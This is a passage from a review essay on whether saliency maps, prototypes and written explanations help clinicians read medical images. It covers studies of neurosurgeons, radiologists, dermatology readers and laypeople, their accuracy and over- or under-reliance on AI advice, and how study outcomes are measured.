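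The threshold for counting a change as reliance is also very low, so a move from 200 to 201 days counts as much as a move to 220. At least a day passed between stages, and a clinician judging by eye might easily give a slightly different answer the second time without any advice. Some of the recorded reliance may therefore be random variation. The article mentions excluding near-identical estimates only for the weight of advice. If they remained in this analysis, small random changes would have decided many of the classifications, because about a third of the initial estimates already fell within the model's range.

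By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the model's estimate and 69.2% with explanations (*p* = 0.3). Nicolson's thesis reports that over-reliance fell from 12% to 10% and under-reliance from 22% to 20%. Clinicians' more common mistake was ignoring the model when it was better than they were.

These percentages don't show whether clinicians could tell good advice from bad. If the model was better than a clinician on 80% of the images, that clinician would reach 80% appropriate reliance by moving towards it every time. A fairer test would report separately how often clinicians followed the model when it was better and how often they resisted it when it was worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two such measures for yes-or-no decisions.

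Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay participants, so an experiment with practising clinicians is valuable despite its small size. Their review also lists example-based explanations, which include prototypes, among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

### A mismatch with clinicians' own methods

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell for some clinicians because the explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves. The clinicians' comments support this. One said the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the new image was in a different position. Another could not understand why some examples came from pregnancies at a completely different stage.

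The second complaint probably arose from a change to the model. An ordinary ProtoPNet ties each prototype to one class, but the researchers removed this restriction because neighbouring ages look alike. A patch from a younger or older fetus could then legitimately count towards the estimate, but a sonographer who had read the instructions as "this fetus is the same age as that one" would have taken it for a mistake.

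The clinicians' reasons were also hard to express as patches. When working alone, they chose features from a list that included the shape of the skull, the amount of amniotic fluid and the size of the fetus relative to the width of the scan. They used an average of 2.8 features per image. A box around one small area cannot show how the head relates to the whole picture. None of the clinicians had experience using heatmaps to analyse images, so some of the difficulty may have been due to unfamiliarity.

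If mismatch is the cause, explanations based on landmarks and measurements, like those in the Danish fetal growth study, should work better. Nobody has tested this for gestational age. Nicolson proposes comparing several kinds of explanation to see whether those closest to clinicians' own reasoning raise trust the most. Higher trust would be an improvement only if it were warranted, as it mostly was for this model.

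All ten clinicians saw the explanations last, after judging the same images twice, which also confounds every comparison between the estimate alone and the estimate with an explanation. Practice could account for the 1.4-day improvement, and boredom for some of the loss of trust. Having a second group repeat the task with only the model's estimate would have separated these effects from those of the explanations.

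The task may have made clinicians unusually willing to accept help. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has years of training in that task, and might rely less on a model or notice more of its mistakes. The study also recorded only first reactions, which might change once sonographers had used the model for months and seen how often it was right.

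## What a saliency map adds to the AI's answer

Clinicians normally see a saliency map together with the AI's answer. If they read scans better with both than with neither, the answer alone could account for the improvement. To find out what the map adds, researchers have to compare the AI with a map against the same AI without one.

Many studies don't compare the AI's answer alone with the answer plus an explanation. Novak (2026), for example, tested software that lists the abnormalities it finds on a head CT and marks them with an overlay, but compared it only with unaided reading. Reviews can also mix the effect of the explanation with that of the answer. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 imaging studies as showing that explanations improved diagnostic performance. One of their two examples is an experiment in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that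 rise came before the surgeons saw an explanation.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues report that experiment in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. For each of 25 MRI scans, the surgeons decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a glioma of grade II or III. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw a saliency map and could change their answer again.

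The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to the model, so the study was a fairer test of saliency maps than most.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer (*p* = 0.002) and 88.5% with the map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35). The 759 individual decisions show what happened at each step:

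| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, surgeon right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI right, surgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong, surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| AI wrong, surgeon wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The AI's answer led surgeons to change 44 decisions, 36 for the better and eight for the worse, a net gain of 28 correct decisions. The saliency map led them to change only 13, nine for the better and four for the worse, a net gain of five.

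Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decision changes prompted by explanations were wrong, but that is only four changes out of 13. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 61%. That range includes the 18% of changes that were wrong when surgeons had seen only the AI's answer.

Jin and colleagues partly attribute the lack of improvement to the map prompting similar numbers of correct and incorrect changes. But the counts, nine and four, are not very close, and a simpler explanation is that the surgeons hardly changed anything. They had already judged the scan twice before seeing the map. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the surgeons to their earlier decisions, and suggest testing what happens when the explanation comes first. The study therefore shows that a map adds little for a surgeon who has already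 considered the AI's answer, but a map shown at the start might have more effect.

Two-thirds of the surgeons asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, and they asked more often when the AI disagreed with them. The surgeons' trust in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw its performance figures, and was 6.6 after they had used it with maps on the 25 scans. The performance figures evidently raised trust more than the maps did.

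### Other tests of saliency maps

Jin and colleagues cite an earlier study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which the AI's answer also made doctors more accurate and adding a heatmap brought no further improvement. Ud Din and colleagues report that in *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), sixteen orthopaedists were likewise no more accurate when coloured saliency maps accompanied the AI's predictions.

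The most negative result comes from breast imaging. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, these began with confidence scores, followed by maps of the tumour's location, and then more detailed maps with confidence scores. The clinicians found the more detailed explanations harder to understand and were less accurate with them than with the simplest version of the AI. Their trust did not change significantly.

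Rezaeian and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, writing only that more explanation does "not always improve" trust or diagnosis. The experiment also changed both the amount and the type of information. A clinician who has to combine a prediction, a location and a confidence level may do worse because there is more to read, rather than because the map is misleading. The result is a good reason not to add detail for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence that a single saliency map does harm.

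*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which concerned wrong advice in mammography. It collected 30 decisions from each of 92 radiologists, 2,760 in total. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, radiologists relied too much on incorrect AI suggestions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced this. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the stray highlights that real attribution methods often produce can't explain the result, but the study also didn't test a real model's maps.

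These were all controlled experiments. In an emergency department, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps as they read chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, but give no figures for how often a change would have been appropriate, so the physicians may already have been right. They also received the prediction and the map together, so the result can't be attributed to the map alone.

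The same review describes a success in routine practice, where Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used real-time AI with Grad-CAM to grade narrowing of the carotid artery on ultrasound and reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres. Going by the review's account, this result has the same weakness as the one from the emergency department, because the improvement could have come from the AI's grading alone.

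### Brain bleeds and X-rays: the favourable results

The best evidence for visual explanations comes from a study of bleeding in the brain. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes the study, a randomised crossover trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It appears to be the trial that Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) described earlier in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

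Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers (other physicians and medical trainees) each reviewed 50 head CT scans in three sessions. They had no AI in one session, saw the AI's prediction in another, and saw the prediction with annotations on the scan in the other. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the cases and wrong for 20%.

Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy with annotated advice compared with unaided reading (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with annotated advice. The figure combines the effects of the answer and the annotations. It also covers only cases in which the advice was correct, and correct advice should make people more accurate with or without a picture.

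The effect on under-reliance is more informative. Gaube and colleagues found that readers often rejected correct advice, especially when uncertain, and that this harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Annotated advice reduced the problem, particularly in difficult cases with a bleed. Readers can reject only advice they have seen, so the comparison is presumably with the AI's answer alone. If so, the annotations helped, though neither source reports by how much.

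The neurosurgeons also erred mostly by not following the AI. After seeing its answer, they still gave 58 wrong grades where the AI was right, but made only eight mistakes by following it when it was wrong. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that ignoring the AI was the more common and more serious problem. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy just by leading clinicians to follow an accurate AI, as probably happened with one clinician in the gestational age study.

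Who benefits probably depends on expertise. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Correct advice with an explanation helped the physicians who were not radiologists. The radiologists were already right in most cases, so they had little room to improve. The analysis included only six cases, though, and correct advice is again an easier test than incorrect advice. In the head CT trial, too, mainly the less specialised readers found annotated advice more useful than plain advice.

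The design of the map also matters. In *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), physicians looked for spinal fractures on X-rays with different versions of a class activation map. Maps from a slightly lower level of the network than usual picked out more focused anatomical landmarks and led to more accurate diagnoses, particularly among experienced physicians.

Famiglini and colleagues also varied the colours. An ordinary heatmap uses the same scheme whatever the model predicts, and a physician in an earlier study had pointed out that this makes it impossible to see the predicted class at a glance. The researchers therefore tried "semantic" colours as an alternative. Physicians at every level of expertise were more accurate with the traditional colours, so developers who had only asked clinicians what they wanted might have chosen the worse design.

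The test used only 18 images and compared one map with another, so it can't show how much either map adds to the AI's answer. It does show that a null result for one heatmap may not apply to others.

### Where to look, but not what is there

Maps often add little, perhaps partly because they confirm where to look without identifying what is there. The neurosurgeons' comments support this. They found the maps useful for locating important features and lesions that are easy to miss, but could not tell what a highlighted area meant. One wondered whether the colour indicated central necrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour), but the map had left a larger area of necrosis unmarked. Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps lacked a description of the feature and a reason it mattered, and suggest combining them with text.

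Inaccurate localisation was the prostate radiologists' main complaint, but it is a less convincing explanation here. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found that SmoothGrad reliably highlighted the correct regions on brain MRI, while Grad-CAM did not. The neurosurgeons did complain about highlights outside the tumour, but they would still have needed to know what the correctly highlighted areas showed.

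If this explanation is right, maps should help more with finding an abnormality than with classifying one. A small bleed is easy to overlook, but a radiologist can usually recognise it once directed to it. A glioma is hard to miss on an MRI scan, and the difficult part is grading it. The results from the head CT trial and the neurosurgeons fit this prediction, as does the gastroenterologist's preference for Grad-CAM for detecting abnormalities and concept heatmaps for characterising them. But the head CT and neurosurgeon studies also differed in their readers, their AI models and the order in which people saw the information. An annotation that marks a suspected bleed may also be simpler and clearer than a saliency map.

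Naming the features may not be enough either. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, 20 Dutch radiologists each assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with AI. Everyone saw the nodules marked on the scan, the AI's classification of each as benign or malignant, and its confidence. Half also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location.

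The list did not significantly change how often radiologists revised their assessments or how confident they were in them. Trust in the AI fell significantly over the seven scans in the group that saw the list (*p* = 0.02). The researchers suggest that the listed characteristics did not consistently support the AI's estimate of malignancy. For example, a radiologist might lose trust in a system that describes a nodule with an irregular margin and then calls it benign.

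The simulation tested named findings, not saliency maps, and the conditions were rather unfavourable. Two radiologists had supplied the characteristics, which the model did not produce and may not have used. Participants believed these characteristics came from the AI, so any mismatch would have looked like faulty reasoning on its part. Named findings that determined the model's answer might have done better. Still, the simulation makes it hard to argue that heatmaps fail only because they lack a label.

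### When the AI is wrong

A plausible map could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The extra mistakes would then cancel out any extra correct answers the map produces when the AI is right, hiding its benefit. This would be worse for patients than a map that adds nothing, which only wastes a few seconds.

In the neurosurgeon study, the saliency map barely changed how often surgeons agreed with the AI when it was wrong. They agreed in 47 of 89 decisions before seeing the map and 46 afterwards. The map led them to switch away from the AI's wrong answer in three decisions and to it in two. But the AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so these figures are very weak evidence about its errors in general.

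The surgeons' ratings show how the problem could arise. The surgeons scored how closely each map matched their own clinical judgment, from 0 to 10. Among four examples that Jin and colleagues published, a map for a correct answer scored 3.1 and a map for an incorrect answer scored 6.7. The researchers note a possible problem with the official grade of the second scan, so the AI may have been right about it. Even so, a surgeon who judged the AI's answers by the quality of their maps would have been misled by the poor map for the correct answer.

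Radiographers seem to trust an AI more when its saliency map agrees with their own reading. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 12 British radiographers who write diagnostic reports to read 18 X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. The radiographers saw a Grad-CAM map before the AI's diagnosis, which is the order that Jin and colleagues wanted someone to try. The correlation between their trust in the AI and their agreement with the map was 0.52 to 0.58, depending on the statistic, compared with 0.31 to 0.37 for agreement with the diagnosis.

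A clinician who trusts an AI because of its map will trust it too much when the map is plausible but the answer is wrong. The radiographers in this study may more often have made the opposite mistake, trusting a fairly accurate AI too little because its maps were poor. The AI's diagnosis matched their consensus on 26 of the 30 examinations, but for abnormal examinations they disagreed with its maps 45.8% of the time and agreed with the location only 22.2% of the time. (They could also report partial agreement.)

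The radiographers said that the AI's feedback, taken as a whole, would have changed their minds in only 0.7% of responses. Rainey and colleagues had no group that saw the diagnosis without a map, and they relied on the radiographers' own reports of whether they would switch, without observing real decisions. The study therefore can't show whether the maps made switching more or less likely.

The breast imaging experiment may be the most direct evidence that explanations make AI errors more persuasive. Ud Din and colleagues cite it and the small study of concept scores and prototypes as evidence that explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. However, Rezaeian and colleagues do not mention this pattern in their abstract.

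Other evidence shows only that saliency maps and similar explanations don't stop clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. The 92 radiologists over-relied on wrong suggestions with or without heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues report that the ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on deliberately misclassified cases. That figure covers several kinds of explanation, and there is no rate for the AI's answer alone, so it can't show that the explanations increased over-reliance.

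Clinicians may not look more closely at a saliency map when they most need to check the AI's advice. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The case that saliency maps fail to prevent automation bias is much stronger than the case that they cause it. The experiments with neurosurgeons, radiographers and lung radiologists may also have underestimated the danger, because they asked clinicians for their own reading before showing them the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a report on research into how AI can make errors more persuasive, lists an unaided first reading and a written record of the radiologist's initial impression among the possible safeguards. A radiologist who opens a scan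 with the heatmap already on it has no such record to compare with the AI's answer.

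## Explanations in words compared with saliency maps

The neurosurgeons could not tell what a coloured area on a saliency map meant, and a written explanation might have made this clear. AI models can now write sentences such as "opacity in the right upper lobe, consistent with pneumonia". Clinicians tend to prefer such text to saliency maps, but in one experiment it made them more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

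### Text, saliency maps or both on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) report that experiment in *Fool Me Once?* The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: the AI's answer alone, the answer with a Grad-CAM saliency map, the answer with a text explanation, and the answer with both.

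The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present, or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition. The same classifier produced all of them, but participants believed they were working with four different AI models.

An explanation can be accurate even when the AI's answer is wrong. If the clouding on the man's X-ray were a tumour, a sentence about opacity in the right upper lobe would be accurate but would support the AI's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia. Three radiologists therefore judged whether each answer was right and separately scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained.

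The researchers had 160 X-rays rated in this way and chose 80 that covered the whole range of scores. The two kinds of correctness were still not independent, because wrong answers usually came with worse explanations. Kayser and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model. They also divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gave four combinations:

| AI's answer | Explanation | Name | What happened |
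|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Better | Convincing | Participants were most likely to call the finding "definitely present" |
| Right | Worse | Confusing | Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with saliency maps |
| Wrong | Better | Misleading | Text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did |
| Wrong | Worse | Revealing | Participants who rejected the answer found saliency maps more useful the worse the maps were |

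When the quality of the explanation matched that of the answer, either because a good explanation came with a correct answer (convincing) or a poor one came with a wrong answer (revealing), participants did best with text and a saliency map together. They were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 4.5 points more than with a map alone and 7.1 points more than with text alone. When the explanation and answer did not match in quality, saliency maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

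Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone and 63.8% of the time otherwise. This greater agreement made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with saliency maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Some of the study's differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, but the benefit of combining text and maps when the explanation and answer matched remained significant.

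Participants nevertheless liked text best. Its average rank was 1.85 out of 4, compared with 2.05 for text with a map, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for saliency maps. Participants guessed that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. The radiologists had generally given the maps higher scores for correctness than the text, though text is more specific and so has more chances to be wrong.

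Perhaps adding a map helped because it gave participants something to compare with the text. If the text mentions the right upper lobe and the map highlights the left, a reader has reason to look again. Adding the map took almost no extra time, with participants spending 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text alone and 43.1 seconds with both.

### A box with a written report

Explanations combining text and pictures also scored well in a survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The 33 respondents rated eight kinds of explanation, as well as having no explanation, from 1 to 5. Only 12% specialised in radiology, and 15% were medical students, although the abstract describes all the respondents as physicians.

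| Average rating | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Respondents in Wagner and Schlippe's study rated heatmaps lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. Adding a report to the heatmap raised its rating for practical use to only 2.88, so respondents wanted a clear location as well as words. However, Wagner and Schlippe made some of their examples by adding a box or a report to a public X-ray, and a real model's boxes may be less tidy.

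Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and respondents trusted 50% of the wrong ones. That second figure covers all the formats together, so it doesn't show whether explanations made wrong diagnoses more convincing. Even with the box and report, 32% of respondents' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

In one of the published examples, the AI diagnosed atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), but the report beside it described a small pneumothorax and did not mention atelectasis. A doctor who compared the two would have known that something was wrong.

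### Laypeople, students and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

Training seems to affect how easily text misleads people. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, and the preprint's main figures match those reported for the published version in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

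The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's prediction with either a confidence score, a Grad-CAM map, three similar images, or a plain-language explanation. In half of the conditions, participants saw the AI's advice from the start, and in the other half they first made a diagnosis without it.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how its help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

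| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text did best overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction and confidence score, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects held, text would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

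Text did not differ significantly from the prediction alone when the AI's right and wrong answers were analyzed separately. But the gap between right and wrong answers was significantly wider with text (*p* = 0.035), which is good evidence that text made laypeople follow the AI more closely. They did so even when the text was poor. When the AI classified a photograph correctly, explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality helped laypeople more as text than as heatmaps or similar images.

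The physicians had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. MIT's account of the study, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes clinicians as catching the AI's errors.

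The accuracy figures don't show that, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. They could have swapped their own wrong diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones without becoming less accurate.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct diagnoses only when the AI was right. After adjustment for expertise in skin disease and other factors, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (*p* = 0.037). Even this measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because it counts people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but gave a different wrong one.

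Physicians improved by 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence score and by 17.7 points with text, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), so the study doesn't establish that physicians do better without a written explanation. Text may have helped them judge their own answers, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI.

When physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose most with text explanations, by 19 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. However, final accuracy did not differ between physicians who saw the advice before making their own diagnosis and those who saw it after.

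### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for text comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses, 2,020 in all.

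A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three outputs from the language model GPT-4, which had received the same descriptions and images:

- a standard answer, with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each
- a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

| | Standard answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
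|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges show how adherence varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with standard answers (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those with five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3).

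Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors holds only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the standard answer rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The advantage over the standard answer came at least partly from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on one more case in 20. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also somewhat more willing to follow correct advice.

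The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step text still did better than the standard answer (*p* = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step text had no significant benefit. They point out that this excludes the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference, but the result leaves real doubt about how much the reasoning contributed.

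The study included no saliency maps, so it can't show that words work better than heatmaps for radiologists. The standard answers also contained some explanation, averaging 63 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step text.

### Why text helped radiologists and misled others

Text explanations clearly misled laypeople looking at moles and non-specialists reading X-rays, but they helped radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. The most obvious difference between these groups is expertise. Xu and colleagues suggest that a physician checks an explanation against what they already know, while a layperson uses it to form an opinion.

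Yet the radiologists who saw five diagnoses usually followed GPT-4's first suggestion even when it was wrong, despite their expertise. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of named options can seem complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. Radiologists may also have made some of the same mistakes without GPT-4. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and tumours in her liver. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first and suggested that the mass might have spread from elsewhere, but the cancer had started in the eye.

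The step-by-step explanation of the same case was easier to check. Its reasoning was that the long-standing blindness suggested an old problem in the eye, and that melanoma there can spread to other organs. The case description already mentioned the blindness and the liver tumours, so a radiologist could test the reasoning without finding anything on the scan.

To check a sentence about a chest X-ray, a reader must find the opacity and decide whether it looks like pneumonia, which a non-specialist may not be able to do. The skin explanations were even harder to check because they relied on matters of degree. For example, when the AI misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, laypeople read that its two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations contained few invented signs but often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest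 that naming a feature, such as an irregular border, can make people see it.

In both the skin and chest X-ray studies, the software wrote each explanation to fit a diagnosis already made, and a justification written this way can sound just as good for a wrong answer as for a right one. In the skin study, one AI model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave that diagnosis, right or wrong, to a separate model, GPT-4V, and asked it to justify the diagnosis from the photograph. GPT-4V had no information about how the first model had reached its answer. The chest X-ray system's explanations were more closely connected to the classifier, since they used its image features.

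In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning, but the published example of step-by-step text gives the diagnosis before the reasons. A language model writes its output in order, so those written reasons can't have led to the diagnosis. A weak step in them is therefore probably a less useful warning of a wrong diagnosis than it would be if the reasons had come first.

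The studies differed in readers, tasks and text, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Researchers could test the effect of the text by giving radiologists the same diagnoses with two kinds of explanation, one written before the model produced its diagnosis and one written afterwards to justify it.

### Fluent text that is not faithful

A written explanation can correctly name an anatomical finding that had no effect on the model's answer. Suppose a model classifies an X-ray as pneumonia because of the portable scanner's marking in the corner, and its written explanation is "consolidation in the right upper lobe". A radiologist would correctly agree that the consolidation is there, but covering the lobe would not change the model's answer. A concept bottleneck model at least computes its diagnosis from the scores of the named findings.

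Kayser and colleagues' correctness ratings measured whether an explanation was factually right about the X-ray, so they would not detect a model's use of a shortcut. A factually right explanation can still help a doctor check one patient's diagnosis, although it doesn't reveal the shortcut.

Rio-Torto (2026), in *WeNLEX*, attributes much of the problem to training. Most systems learn to write explanations by imitating human-written examples, so they learn what a good explanation sounds like but not what the classifier used. WeNLEX instead uses an image generator to turn each explanation back into an X-ray, then compares the classifier's internal features for the generated and original images. If the text leaves out something the classifier relied on, the two sets of features should differ. However, the generator might add the missing detail itself because that detail often accompanies the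 findings in the text, and the test could then miss the omission.

Models that read both images and text may hardly use the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, changed the text that accompanied chest X-rays and found that the text dominated the models' decisions, even when the image contained the evidence. The same problem may affect the radiology cases, because their descriptions already named many of the findings. GPT-4 could have written convincing reasoning about a scan mainly from the description.

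Adding a saliency map to a written explanation does not make the text faithful to what drove the model's answer, and the map may not be faithful either. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the heatmaps they tested "reassuring but not faithful". The map and the text could agree with each other and both be wrong.

Another option is to warn readers about weak explanations. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports that showing people scores for an explanation's quality can reduce over-reliance. One score measures whether the text matches the image, which would help with invented findings but not with the man's X-ray, where the consolidation is real.

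Developers can also ask the model to describe the image before it gives a diagnosis. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this with 200 skin images in which the researchers had covered the lesion. The model should have declined to answer, but it diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in 88% of cases. When it had to describe the visible features first, it declined in 72% of cases and still gave a diagnosis in the rest.

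## How usability and trust should be measured

Non-specialist readers of chest X-rays liked written explanations best, but these explanations also made them more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. Researchers who had collected only ratings would have recommended written explanations. Studies of imaging explanations often measure whether clinicians trust the AI, but rarely measure whether the explanations protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

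### What 51 studies measured

In their 2026 review, Ud Din and colleagues recorded which outcomes 51 studies measured explicitly, for example with a rating scale or a test of diagnostic accuracy, and what those studies found.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results | Mixed, null or negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
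| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Safety here means protection against automation bias. The rows are not directly comparable. A positive result for trust means that trust rose, whether or not it was warranted, while a positive result for preference means that clinicians had a clear favourite, whichever it was.

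Both positive safety results came from systems that did more than attach an explanation to an answer. One gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar cases instead of an overlay.

The median study had ten clinicians, and 21 of the 51 studies collected opinions without measuring whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Their counts of studies at high, moderate and low risk (31, 13 and 8) add up to 52 instead of 51, as do their counts of the four types of study design, but one extra study makes little difference to the percentages.

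Ud Din and colleagues automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and any with 10 to 19 as moderate risk at best. They adapted these thresholds from research on expert panels and interviews, and call them "somewhat arbitrary". A small sample makes a study imprecise but not necessarily biased, and a large study can still be biased or measure the wrong thing. For example, one of the eight low-risk studies surveyed 97 clinicians about their perceptions but did not test their diagnoses.

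The GANterfactual experiment is also among the eight, although most of its participants were laypeople. The review reports a total of 861 clinicians, with between 1 and 118 per study, so it apparently counts all 118 people in that experiment as clinicians. If so, about one in eight of the 861 was a layperson.

### Usability, satisfaction and trust questionnaires

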